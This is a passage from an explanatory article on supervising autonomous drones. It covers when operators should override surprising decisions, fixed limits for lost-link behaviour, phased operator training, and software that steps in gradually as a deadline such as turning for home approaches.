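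Search's own best example comes from the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of these drones. The software had to hold a height and speed and choose which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn, so he overrode it with a pre-planned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a possible collision.

The override fits his argument better than it first appears, because judging a surprise on its merits includes considering what happens if it is a fault. Suppose overriding a good decision wastes two minutes of flight, while failing to override a bad one destroys the aircraft, which is equivalent to losing 30 minutes. If p is the probability that the surprise is a fault, overriding is better when 30p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above about 6%. If failing to override a bad decision would waste only three minutes, the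 operator should override only when p is above 40%. A test pilot close to other aircraft should therefore override much more readily than a search operator whose drone has taken an odd route over an empty hillside.

Search proposes a manual to help operators estimate p. The manual would cover supervising autonomous aircraft in general, so the same guidance could apply to several types. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, which may differ from how hard it is for a person. For example, software trained to stay inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a new type of mission than to an area of another shape. Simulations would show how reliable the software is at each task. The manual would also rate a task as harder if the operator will have little time to give commands, as when a fighter pilot can send only one every five minutes.

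The weak point is applying simulation results to combat. Search acknowledges that sensor data may be worse on a live mission, and that a bug in the latest update could cause errors no matter how much training the software has had. A 2% failure rate measured in a simulator might greatly underestimate the rate in a smoky valley.

There is also a strong case for machines that do what people expect. *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports on a paper in which Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank, argues that the Air Force must get the teaming right from the start so that autonomous aircraft do what is both needed and expected. A predictable aircraft helps people who can't question it. The pilot of a helicopter dropping water on the fire can avoid a search drone if its lost-link route is on the map, but can't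 judge whether an unannounced detour is a good one. Engineers can also test a fixed routine thoroughly, but can test only a sample of the responses a freer system could produce.

Predictability matters most when the link to the aircraft is down. Search's advice depends on the operator being able to see what the aircraft is doing and having time to assess it. Without a link, the operator knows only what they knew before take-off, so no one can judge a surprising decision until afterwards.

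A team can combine the two approaches by setting fixed limits and leaving the autonomous system free to choose within them. An aircraft that loses its link in the valley might have two minutes to try to restore it by any means, provided it stays within its search area and above a minimum height. If that failed, it would fly home along a published route. The helicopter pilot would know which area to avoid and for how long, and the aircraft would often be able to finish its search.

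### Practising for surprises

Stensrud and colleagues propose training operators in three phases. Operators first learn what the system can do in settings that vary in complexity and speed of change. They then see how its abilities change as conditions shift, for example when a quiet area fills with unfamiliar people and vehicles. Finally, they plan and carry out simulated missions where they must choose how closely to work with the machines, and get feedback on whether the choice worked.

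In the valley, the operator might leave all four aircraft to search alone in clear weather, share some decisions with them as smoke builds, and work closely with each one when crews and walkers are both near the flames. The last phase would also include missions that get easier again, because an operator has to know when to hand work back to the aircraft. The researchers have not yet tested the programme, so whether it would teach people to foresee changes better than ordinary practice does is unclear.

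One CSIRO operator recommended a simpler approach, in which new operators start by watching the robots explore alone. Doing this had raised the CSIRO operators' own opinion of what the robots could do, even after two years or more of experience with the system. Starting this way should reduce needless interventions. But people who see only successful runs may learn to trust the robots too much, so trainees should also watch some runs that fail.

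Better still, trainees should practise handling failures themselves. None of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined included this practice, although other research suggests that it changes how people work with automation. With it, the harm after breakdowns might have been smaller. A trainer could freeze a battery gauge on one flight, change the wind on the next, and have an aircraft turn home early for a good reason on a third. Some of the events should not be faults, because otherwise trainees would learn to override every surprise.

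### Stepping in by degrees

Software can also help when the operator has missed something. If it corrects every mistake immediately, the operator may stop checking and lose track of the situation. It could instead do as little as possible at first and more as time runs out.

The software times its help by working backwards from the last moment when action would still be useful. Suppose an aircraft must turn for home by minute 20. The software allows the operator one minute to respond: 10 seconds to notice the problem, 25 to understand it and 25 to choose and send a command. It stays silent until minute 19 because the operator still has time to handle the problem without help. After that, it acts only if the operator has fallen behind this schedule.

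| Time | What the software does if the operator hasn't reacted |
|---|---|
| 19:00 | Highlights the aircraft on the map |
| 19:10 | Briefly replaces the camera picture with "Aircraft 3 must turn back" |
| 19:35 | Offers a command that the operator only has to confirm |
| 20:00 | Turns the aircraft round and tells the operator |

The second step draws on the French experiment, because an operator who has missed a highlighted icon may also miss a brighter one. The times should also allow for slow reactions. If an operator who is busy with something else needs 27 seconds to recover from it, the first step should come at about 18:33.

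Engineers have built an assistant on these principles for a pilot who had to fly an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft while interpreting its pictures. It was designed to prevent errors such as running out of fuel, breaking airspace rules or flying within range of enemy air defences. The approach suits problems that develop over minutes, but if two aircraft are about to collide, the software should separate them at once and explain afterwards.

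Gradual help can still make operators complacent, because they may learn that the aircraft will turn back by itself if they do nothing. A team could check for this by recording which step the operator responds to on each flight. If the operator responds at 19:00 in the first week and at 19:35 a month later, they have begun to leave the job to the software.
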